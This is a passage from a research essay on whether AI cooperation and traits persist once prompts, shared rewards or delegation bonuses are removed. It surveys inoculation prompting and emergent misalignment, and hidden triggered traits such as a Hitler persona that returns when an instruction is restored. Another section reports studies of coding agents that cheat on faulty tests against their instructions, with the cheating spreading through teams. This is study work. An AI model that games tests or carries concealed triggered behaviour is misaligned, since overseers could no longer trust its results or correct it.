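When a collective is distilled into one model, much of its accuracy survives, but the model replaces the collective, so this is not endogenization. The model has no members who could leave, free ride or train a newcomer. Even in Chain-of-Agents, all the roles depend on the same weights, so a flaw in them can affect every role at once.

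Animals also began as groups of cells and are now single individuals, but the yeast plasmids that fused into one ring are a closer comparison to a distilled student. Even so, the ring still contains both the red and green genes, which copy themselves together, while the student contains no identifiable part that descends from any particular debater. There was also less of a collective to lose in the first place, because the five debaters were copies of one model and differed only in what they had written.

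To preserve a team, a developer could instead distil each member's instructions into a separate copy of the model, then run the copies together without those instructions to see whether they still divide the work. A stricter test would replace one copy with a model that had not been through this distillation. If working with the others led it to take on the missing role, the team would be maintaining itself somewhat as a firm does when it trains new staff.

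### Inoculation: a prompt that keeps a trait out

Training with a prompt can also have the opposite effect. *Inoculation prompting* is used when a dataset teaches a useful skill together with an unwanted trait. Developers train the model on these examples with an added instruction to show the trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the trait less than if it had been trained without the instruction.

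In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Afterwards it answered ordinary requests in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half of the training data, the trained model never answered in Spanish. Adding a similar instruction to the French half removed French instead.

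The method also works against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced the rate of harmful answers from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the weights less. As a rough illustration, the standard training loss pushes the model towards an answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that answer. If a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.999 to 0.05.

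This account predicts that the instructions that best bring out a trait also best inoculate against it. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90, across four settings, between how strongly an instruction brought out a trait and how well it inoculated against it. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish. A similar test with a character who wrote in capital letters gave a weaker result.

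Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer another explanation for part of the effect. They found that training with even an arbitrary instruction in the prompt can lead a model to acquire the trait but show it only when that instruction is present.

There is evidence for both explanations. One model that Wichers and colleagues tested ignored every instruction to cheat on coding tasks before it was trained. The instructions still inoculated it against cheating, which is hard to explain by reduced surprise. But unrelated instructions worked much worse in the same experiment, so the content of the instruction matters too.

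### Absent or only hidden

The two explanations differ on whether the trait is in the weights. If nothing in training led the model to learn it, restoring the instruction should produce only what the model could do before training. If the model learned the trait but shows it only when given the instruction, restoring the instruction should bring the trait back in full.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography without naming him. The models called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the question used the same format as those examples. Ten other models were inoculated by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1 percent of answers. The nine models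 in which inoculation had worked gave it almost every time once the instruction was restored. The instruction does not mention Hitler, so the association must have come from training. Some models also gave the name when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

The trait disappears when its trigger is removed, but the model can still produce it, just as the cyanobacterium can still form filaments. But the hidden trait is not always so strong. In most of the models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation did not make the model more willing to follow a request for the unwanted behaviour.

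Newer versions are designed to make the trigger harder to find. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English name of the trait with a specially trained token. When users typed the English name, at most 8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 12 to 32 percent after ordinary inoculation. A related method in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) was less secure, since mentioning a quarantine, which resembled the training prompts, raised the rate from 21 to 51 percent.

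Distillation and inoculation both use a prompt that calls for a trait, but they have opposite effects because they differ in which model sees the prompt during training. In distillation, only the teacher sees it, so the student has to produce the behaviour without it. In inoculation, the model being trained sees the prompt, which already accounts for the behaviour. Galbiati and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who learned less about a partner when the partner cooperated under threat of a fine. A team of agents that always trains with its coordinating instructions may likewise never learn to coordinate without them.

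### What happens under further training

A behaviour that works without its prompt may still not survive later changes to the weights. Unlike a population of bacteria, a model does not mutate while people use it, so a distilled behaviour can last for years because nobody has trained the model again. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller set of examples, is the equivalent of introducing invaders.

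Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are *elastic*, meaning that they tend to keep or return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. A model first learns from an enormous body of text (pretraining), then from a much smaller set of examples of desired behaviour (alignment training). Ji and colleagues treat both stages as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. They argue that the pretraining text influences the model more because there is so much more of it. The model therefore resists alignment at first (*resistance*), and later fine-tuning in the opposite direction returns it towards its pretrained behaviour (*rebound*).

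They also report that more deeply aligned models revert faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that larger models lose their alignment faster at first and more slowly later. This seems to be the opposite of a ratchet, in which more time under a scaffold makes reversion harder.

However, a faster fall does not by itself show that deeper training is less durable. Suppose a more deeply trained model scores 90 on an alignment test, a less deeply trained one scores 60, and each step of fine-tuning closes a tenth of the remaining gap to a pretrained score of 20. The more deeply trained model loses 7 points in the first step and the other loses 4, but the first stays ahead throughout. Deeper training would be less durable only if the more deeply trained model ended up below the other after the same amount of fine-tuning.

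Training designed to reverse a behaviour is also a more severe test of its persistence than ordinary fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers about ten times as often when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, though still in only 0.41 percent of cases. The later training had removed nearly all of the trait but left a trace that ordinary tests would miss.

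The order of training made a large difference. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of example in a single round of training, with insecure code making up 20 percent, the code-like prompt produced misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. Keeping examples of a behaviour in the training mix, even as a minority, may therefore preserve it. A developer could use this to protect a desirable distilled trait, but the trait would then depend on continued training examples, which are also a form of external support.

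The kind of later training probably also matters. Ye and colleagues distilled instructions about harmful posts into a model, then tested how much medical knowledge it had kept. On-policy training preserved about 4 percentage points more accuracy than the older method. They did not measure how long the distilled behaviour lasts under later training.

To compare how well distilled and prompted coordination survive further training, an experimenter could distil a team's instructions into some copies of its agents, leave other copies with the written instructions, and train all of them on the same unrelated tasks. The distilled copies might lose their coordination as training changes the weights that produce it. The prompted copies might also become worse at following instructions, but their developer could revise the text without any new training.

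## Multi-agent reinforcement learning after shared rewards are removed

Developers can also get agents to work together by changing the reward they learn from. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to earn more. In *multi-agent* reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once, so each one learns while the others' behaviour keeps changing.

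An individual reward pays an agent for its own results, while a shared reward pays it for the results of the whole group. Mixtures are possible too. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share *s* of its own reward and give the rest to the others in equal parts. An agent then receives

s × (own reward) + (1 − s) × (average reward of the others)

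At *s* = 1 the reward is purely individual. In a group of *n* agents, *s* = 1/*n* gives everyone the group average.

Sharing rewards is most useful in a *social dilemma*, where the group earns more whenever a member cooperates, a member can sometimes earn more by defecting, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The public goods game from economics is one example. In these settings, shared reward is an external support for cooperation, and a developer can remove it in two ways.

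One way to remove shared rewards is to stop training and freeze the policies. Like a distilled model that nobody trains again, frozen agents keep their policies only because nothing can change them, so their persistence is little evidence of endogenization. Another way is to continue training on individual rewards, so that each agent can learn whether defecting increases its own reward.

### Two games with opposite outcomes

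Whether cooperation survives continued learning depends largely on the game. The table shows what a player earns in two simple games, first when each player receives an individual reward and then when both receive the average of their rewards. In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes two hunters, and defecting means catching a hare alone.

| Player's choice, partner's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma, individual | Prisoner's Dilemma, shared | Stag hunt, individual | Stag hunt, shared |
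|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns a player more than defecting while the players share rewards (3 against 2.5 if the partner cooperates, 2.5 against 1 if the partner defects). Once sharing ends, defecting earns more in both cases (5 against 3, and 1 against 0). Players who keep learning will therefore return to defection, however long they cooperated before.

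In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on how many others cooperate. If a share *p* of the possible partners hunt stags, an individually rewarded stag hunter earns 4*p* on average and a hare hunter earns 3, so hunting stags pays only if *p* exceeds 0.75. With sharing, the averages are

stag: 4p + 1.5(1 − p)

hare: 1.5p + 3(1 − p)

and stags pay once *p* exceeds 0.375. A group that starts at 0.5 would collapse on individual reward but moves towards full cooperation under sharing. If sharing ends after the group has passed 0.75, cooperation continues to spread. If it ends earlier, the group falls back. Sharing does not help a group that starts below 0.375.

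How long rewards must be shared depends on the starting value of *p*. In a simple model of learning, *p* changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) times the advantage of hunting stags. In this model, a group that starts at 0.4 takes about 2.4 times as long to reach 0.75 as one that starts at 0.5.

The stag hunt thus meets Doulcier and colleagues' conditions for hysteresis. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet the first condition, because it has only one stable outcome without the scaffold.

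This applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players treat as a single encounter. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future enough. Suppose that two players meet repeatedly and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If a reward in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now, cooperating pays as long as

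δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Mutual defection is also stable, so the repeated game has two stable outcomes, like the stag hunt. A period of shared reward could then have a lasting effect.

### Switching off a planning agent

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) reports an early experiment that tested removal directly. It added a *planning agent* that could reward or penalize two learners after seeing what they did. The planner estimated how each incentive would change the learners' next update and chose incentives that would raise their combined reward.

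Each learner had a single adjustable number that set its probability of cooperating, which started at 0.25. The learners played 4,000 rounds with the planner and then 4,000 without it. They played versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, as well as *Chicken*, also called the Snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better choice only if the partner defects. The table shows the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

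| Game | Never had a planner | With the planner | After the planner was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The stag hunt result is a clear case of persistence, because learners who never had the planner failed in the same game. With the payoffs that Baumann and colleagues used, hunting stags is the better choice if the partner does so more than half the time. The learners started below that threshold and were far above it when the planner stopped.

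The figure for Chicken is harder to interpret. Mutual cooperation is not stable in this game, since a player who defects against a cooperator earns 3.5 instead of 3. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Some learners may still have been shifting toward defection when the experiment ended.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner at first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to fining defection. Hardly anyone defected, so its payments shrank almost to nothing while it was still active. Yet cooperation collapsed when the threat of fines was removed. A developer could therefore easily mistake shrinking payments for endogenization when the agents still need the scheme.

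Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation then averaged 69 percent but varied greatly between runs. They suggest that the most effective way to help in this game is to make it more attractive for both players to hunt the stag and less attractive for both not to, and redistribution cannot do either.

### Gifts and temporary randomness

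A planner needs authority over everyone's rewards, but in *gifting*, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, agents can give part of their own reward to one another. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues studied gifts that reduce the giver's reward by exactly the amount the others receive.

In a game played once, giving a gift always leaves a player worse off than making the same move without giving. Gifts therefore add no new *Nash equilibria* in which no player randomizes. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. But agents that are still learning sometimes give anyway, and this can change which equilibrium they reach. In one of the stag hunts, a lone hunter lost 6 points, so hunting was worthwhile only if the partner hunted at least seven times in eight. A gift of 10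 points from a partner who stayed behind turned that loss into a gain of 4.

Wang and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks from 1,024 random starting points in each game. The share of pairs that learned to hunt together was:

| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting alone carried a large penalty. When the penalty was smaller, gifts did slight harm, perhaps because the extra options made the game harder to learn. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs of agents never learned to hunt together.

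This support ends without outside intervention, because agents stop giving gifts as they learn that giving does not increase their own reward. In repeated games, however, an agent can make its cooperation depend on receiving a gift, so gifts may become permanent. The same could happen when agents learn to set incentives for one another. Willis and colleagues cite a 2020 method in which agents choose incentives according to how these will shape the others' learning, and a partner trained this way might cooperate only while the incentives last.

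A developer can also temporarily change how random the learners' choices are. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, analysed learners whose choices are partly random. In one of their examples, two players earn 10 and 2 if both choose the first option, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The players start near the second outcome. If the first player's choices become about one and a half times as random, that outcome becomes unstable and the first player switches to the first option. After the randomness returns to its old level, the first player chooses the first option 99.7 percent of the time.

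A temporary flat tax can have the same effect, because smaller payoffs give players less reason to choose carefully. The new outcome has a higher combined reward but leaves the second player worse off. A trait that persists after a temporary intervention can thus benefit the group without benefiting every member.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Shared reward can create an equilibrium that disappears with it. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The developer gives every state of the game a number Φ, its potential, which might be higher when two hunters are close to a stag. When the game moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent receives a bonus of

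γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later.

These bonuses cancel out over a whole game. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the game passes through states with potentials of 1, 4 and 2, and it ends in a state with potential 0. The three bonuses are 2.6, −2.2 and −2. Discounted to the start, they add up to

2.6 + 0.9 × (−2.2) + 0.81 × (−2) = −1

which is minus the potential of the first state. Any other route from the same start gives the same total. The bonuses therefore cannot make a worse policy better than the best one, although they can guide an agent towards the best one sooner.

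The argument extends to several agents because adding the same amount to the payoff of each of a player's options doesn't change its best reply. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based bonuses preserve every Nash equilibrium and are the only bonuses guaranteed to do so in every game. *ARMS* (2026), a method for shaping rewards automatically, builds on results of this kind.

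Even when the bonuses leave the set of equilibria unchanged, they can affect which equilibrium agents learn. Agents respond to the bonus at each step long before they learn that the bonuses cancel out. If the potential rises near the stag, two hunters may learn to go there together before they learn to prefer hares. A badly chosen potential could just as easily draw them apart. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) notes that a fixed shaping function may lead learners to a less desirable equilibrium, and *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping may improve or worsen performance.

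Shaping is therefore well suited to temporary use. A cooperative equilibrium that agents reach with its help still exists after the bonuses stop. However, shaping cannot produce lasting cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because that game has no cooperative equilibrium. The proofs also concern ideal players, and *SAT-MARL* notes that learning with deep neural networks is not guaranteed to reach an optimum.

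### Larger games

The online game *Agar.io* includes difficulties of teamwork that a two-choice game leaves out. Players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can trap prey together, but they have to stay close, and the larger one may eat its partner. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents under several altered rewards, picked the pair that did best under the original reward, and continued training it on that reward.

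In the standard version of the game, the best pair had trained on fully shared reward. It cooperated 2.2 times per game, and 2.0 times after further training on individual reward. This is limited evidence of persistence, because pairs from an equally large set trained only on individual reward cooperated 1.9 times.

Better evidence comes from a version in which losing mass carried no penalty. The best pair had learned without any reward for eating its partner, so the support was the absence of a temptation rather than a shared reward. When Tang and colleagues restored that reward, the pair's cooperation rose from 1.6 to 2.0 times per game, while the comparison pairs never cooperated. The agents also learned to feed each other by taking turns letting the partner eat part of their mass. Because the experimenters had chosen a pair that already did well under the original reward, the result shows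 that such cooperation can last, but not how often it would. They ran each experiment only three times.

The same paper shows why a temporary change of reward can matter so much. It proves an upper limit on how often a standard learning method, starting from random points, finds the cooperative outcome of a stag hunt. The limit is 44 percent for the stag hunt in the first table and falls towards zero as the loss from hunting alone grows.

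Willis and colleagues used larger groups. In *Commons Harvest*, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. Selfish agents soon stripped the patches. When the experimenters gradually increased sharing, the group's total reward rose from about 208 with *s* at 0.46 to 540 with *s* at 0.29. Agents had to give away about 70 percent of their reward to escape the selfish outcome. In *Clean Up*, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, they had to give away slightly more.

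The experimenters never reduced sharing after a group had learned to cooperate, but their other results suggest what would happen. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than a selfish group needed. Cooperation and selfishness may therefore both be stable at that level. If so, a cooperative group could probably keep cooperating after a small drop in sharing. But if sharing ended completely, the group would probably return to stripping the patches, because the selfish policy in *Commons Harvest* earned more than the restrained one however many others showed restraint.

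Sharing rewards can also make agents more dependent on sharing. In one run of *Clean Up*, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned. Without sharing, it would earn nothing from cleaning, and further learning would push it back towards picking apples. Division of labour made reversion harder in the digital organisms of Conlin and colleagues, but here it depends on continued sharing.

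One part of the study did remove a scaffold, which was training alone or in small groups rather than a shared reward. Agents first trained alone, and the experimenters then added players one at a time, with each agent keeping its own reward throughout. In *Commons Harvest*, groups of two to four did well, but restraint collapsed with five or more. In a third game, *Externality Mushrooms*, agents can eat mushrooms that reward only the eater or mushrooms that reward everyone. Eating one kind makes more of that kind grow, so the shared kind is better in the long run even for a selfish agent. Groups that grew gradually kept eating shared mushrooms at full size, while agents that started in a full group ate almost only the selfish kind. As in the two simple games, the habit lasted where individual reward supported it.

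There is even less evidence for language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that standard reinforcement learning often leads small networks to defect in social dilemmas. It trains language models with a different method, *Advantage Alignment*, which takes into account that the other agent is also learning. In three two-player games, the resulting agents earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy partners. This shows that training can produce cooperation between language models, but it does not test whether the cooperation persists after the support that produced it is removed. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a team of language models on a shared reward and then on individual rewards, nor one that does this in a large environment with many agents. Predictions about such teams therefore rest on results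 from small games and much simpler learners.

### Other reasons why cooperation changes

Even if someone ran such an experiment and cooperation declined, the end of shared reward might not be the cause, because continued training can destroy cooperation by itself. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) kept training two agents that already cooperated in a game of production and exchange, without changing the incentives.

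Many learning programs include a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. It often shares part of its network with the policy, so training the critic also changes the policy. The experimenters multiplied all rewards by a constant, which leaves the best strategies the same but makes the critic's updates larger. They counted cooperation as lost after five failed checks in a row. Out of 60 runs in each condition, the number that lost cooperation was:

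| Rewards multiplied by | Critic can change the shared part | Critic cannot change it | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

Separating the critic does not always help. In a small version of *Clean Up*, with a common training method called Adam, every run lost cooperation, even those without a critic.

A removal test needs a control group that continues training on the shared reward. It also has to keep the rewards similar in size. If a developer gives each of seven agents the group's total reward and then switches to individual rewards, the switch makes each agent's reward much smaller as well as reducing its incentive to cooperate. After the switch, the critic's estimates are still based on the old reward. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the critic first while keeping the policies fixed.

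Exploration, the random variation that lets agents discover better actions, can also reduce cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. All the agents used the same network. The more they explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, although the payoffs and the amount of randomness in the final test were the same. The decline was smaller when the network also received information about the current level of exploration and the stage of training. A developer who increases exploration when ending a shared reward, perhaps to help agents adapt, could mistake a resulting drop in cooperation for a response to the new incentives.

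New partners can raise or lower cooperation. Tang and colleagues trained an agent to adjust to different partners in a game where two players can catch a monster together. The pair caught the monster about 21 times per game when the agent had an unfamiliar, cooperative partner, but fewer than 3 times when it had an unfamiliar partner that only ate apples. The agent's policy was the same in both cases, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it had lost the ability to cooperate. Two agents that learned together may also cooperate only because each fits the other's behavior. To separate these effects from the effect of removing the shared reward, an experimenter would have to introduce the same newcomers into teams that still receive it.

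## Whether AI teams would keep their organization once developers stop selecting for it

The agents in those games had little besides their policies, so any lasting cooperation had to be in the policies. But in a team of language-model agents, much of the organization is in text and software outside the models. *InconLens* (2026) distinguishes four team designs: hierarchical, centralized, decentralized, and shared message pool. Centralized teams are among the most common. In them, one agent, the *orchestrator*, splits a request into subtasks, assigns them to other agents, follows their progress and decides when to stop.

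A team's organization can be in four places:

| Place | Example | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A tendency to delegate instead of working alone | A developer trains the model again |
| Harness (the program around the models) | A tool for starting other agents, or a fixed order of turns | A developer rewrites the program |
| Role prompts | An instruction to check the others' calculations | A developer or another agent edits the text |
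| Shared memory and files | A list of open tasks, or a record of earlier work | Agents write to it as they go |

Developers release the model versions that score best in tests. They also compare team designs, for example by varying the number of agents, and keep the workflows that solve the most problems.

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) let the team do part of this selection itself. One of three models read transcripts of the team's earlier attempts at a problem and proposed changes to a written strategy, which set the roles, the stages of discussion and who would read what. The team tried each new strategy on that problem and, if it worked, on five others. Up to ten strategies went into a fixed collection. After learning from only 15 competition problems, the mathematics team averaged 66.7 percent on five sets of problems, while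 its best member averaged 48.8 percent. The team would have averaged 59.0 percent if it had solved only the problems that at least one member could solve alone, so some solutions came from the discussion.

The strategies kept working on new problems after selection ended, but only because the harness carried them out each time. The learning changed no weights and the strategies were stored in a file, so the team would lose them if someone deleted it.

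### Four ways for selection to stop

A developer who stops selecting for teamwork may still change the team in other ways. The likely outcome depends on which changes continue:

| What happens next | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer freezes the team and keeps using it | Organization persists, except where agents alter shared files | Nothing changes the weights, code or prompts |
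| The developer trains each model on tasks it does alone | Habits that only help a team fade from the weights | Training no longer rewards them and may penalize them |
| The developer replaces members with other models | Prompts, code and files carry over, but learned habits may not | A new model has different weights |
| Users choose among competing teams | Organization persists where it makes results better, faster or cheaper | Users mostly see results and prices |

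Freezing a model's weights preserves its traits but doesn't ensure that they would last through further training. Training agents on tasks they do alone is more likely to remove team habits, though it may not remove all of them. Checking its calculations helps an agent even when it works alone, while waiting for a colleague's report only slows it down, so the habit of waiting should disappear first. The role prompts would survive such training, though the model might follow them less well.

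If users replace developers in selecting AI teams, selection continues, but users may favour less organization than developers did. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) found that increasing a team from 64 to 256 agents raised the cost 4.6-fold without improving quality. Customers who pay by use would probably stop using the larger team.

### A bonus for delegation that shrank to zero

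Developers have already withdrawn one support on purpose. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how they trained an orchestrator to run many sub-agents at once. The sub-agents' weights stayed fixed, and only the orchestrator learned. Its reward was

λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (rate at which sub-agents finish) + (reward for the result)

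The first term counters what Kimi Team call *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator ends up doing everything itself. But an orchestrator can get that bonus by starting many useless sub-agents, so the second term rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. Kimi Team reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result.

The team kept delegating, and its parallel work increased gradually during training. The finished team scored 78.4 percent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, while the same model working alone scored 60.6 percent. However, a single agent that cleared its history whenever the history grew too long scored 74.9 percent, so much of the team's lead on this test may come from having more room for text.

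The result resembles the stag hunt, where temporary support moves learners from a poor stable outcome to a better one. But other supports for delegation remained in place. Kimi Team limited the number of *critical steps*, which they count as

sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Kimi Team's training still favoured parallel work after the bonus for it ended. Suppose a question requires checking twelve websites, at five steps each. A single agent needs 60 steps, while an orchestrator that starts twelve sub-agents in one step needs only six, because the sub-agents work at the same time. Kimi Team also built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits.

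The harness encouraged delegation in the final tests too. The description of the tool for assigning tasks advised launching several agents at once whenever possible. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, while each sub-agent could take 100.

Kimi Team do not report what happens if the bonus is never used, or after the step limit ends. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, also interprets the bonuses as a temporary scaffold, but notes that the company disclosed too little for others to reproduce the method. The method in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and its sub-agents together on final results and never rewards speed or parallel work. Comparing the two methods on the same tasks could show whether the temporary bonus has any lasting effect.

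An outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), found that Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The extra delegation could be left over from the bonus. But Qwen3.5 also ran many sub-agents at once, so a high number doesn't by itself show the effect of Kimi Team's training.

### Conventions among agents

Some organization arises without any developer selecting for it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention a wider group. Populations of 24 agents still settled on a single letter and then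 kept it. For three of the four models, they settled within about 15 rounds.

Once every agent uses the same letter, an agent that chooses another loses points. Such a convention therefore needs no outside enforcement, though it can be fragile. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had agreed on one of two letters and added agents that always chose the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in 48, to 67 percent.

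Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter without any such pressure. Before their first encounter, individual agents had shown no significant preference between the two letters. The preference developed as they responded to one another, so a developer who tested the agents one at a time would not have predicted the switch.

The convention was in the agents' recent memories, not their weights. If a developer cleared all the memories at once, the population would have to start again and might settle on a different letter. Replacing one agent should matter much less. When there were two letters to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents whose first choice failed switched 97 percent of the time, so a newcomer would probably adopt the convention almost immediately, though one running a different model might not.

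### How cheating spreads and how much of it lasts

Agents can also pick up collective habits that developers do not want. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Most of them used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

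When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared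 with 82 percent if it marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent of the time for the others. In networks that worked on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

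Other experiments tested whether the habit of cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if the predecessor had started with an empty record. The weights never changed, so most of the habit depended on the earlier conversation and was lost when only the notes were passed on.

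### Teams with and without a coordinator

If a team's organization came only from its coordinator, removing the coordinator should make the team worse. Dochkina compared four designs using eight agents and had another language model grade their work from 0.25 to 1:

| Design | What agents know when they choose or receive a role | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent's plan, which assigns the roles | 0.640 |
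| Fixed order of turns | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Announced intentions | The roles that others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Full autonomy | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Removing the coordinator improved the results only when the harness set the order in which agents worked and let them see what others had finished. That order is itself an external support. Agents with a coordinator also worked in parallel and could not build on one another's results, so the benefit may come more from seeing finished work than from agents choosing their own roles.

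The effect of removing fixed roles also depends on the model. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), while teams of GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). A team that no longer needs assigned roles could therefore need them again after a developer replaces its models.

Other research is less favourable to teams without imposed structure. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El et al., 2026) found that self-organizing teams did worse than their best member, by up to 41.1 percent on machine-learning tests, even when the experimenters told them who the expert was. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams without a leader made conflicting changes, spent effort on communication and had to wait for slow members. But some coordination seems to come from the model itself. In *Leadership as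 Coordination Control* (2026), an ordinary language model acting as coordinator ended discussions almost immediately when the members already agreed, although it had no rule for doing so.

Dochkina also disrupted teams of 32 agents by removing random members, removing the central member, or replacing a quarter of the models. Quality recovered within one round each time. But the harness still determined how the agents could interact, so the recovery does not show that the members maintained the structure themselves.

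In the tests where agents chose their own roles, the roles hardly persisted. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names and invented new ones for each task. They remained able to organize themselves, but they didn't keep any particular organization from one task to the next.

### The arguments for and against persistence

The case for persistence runs as follows:

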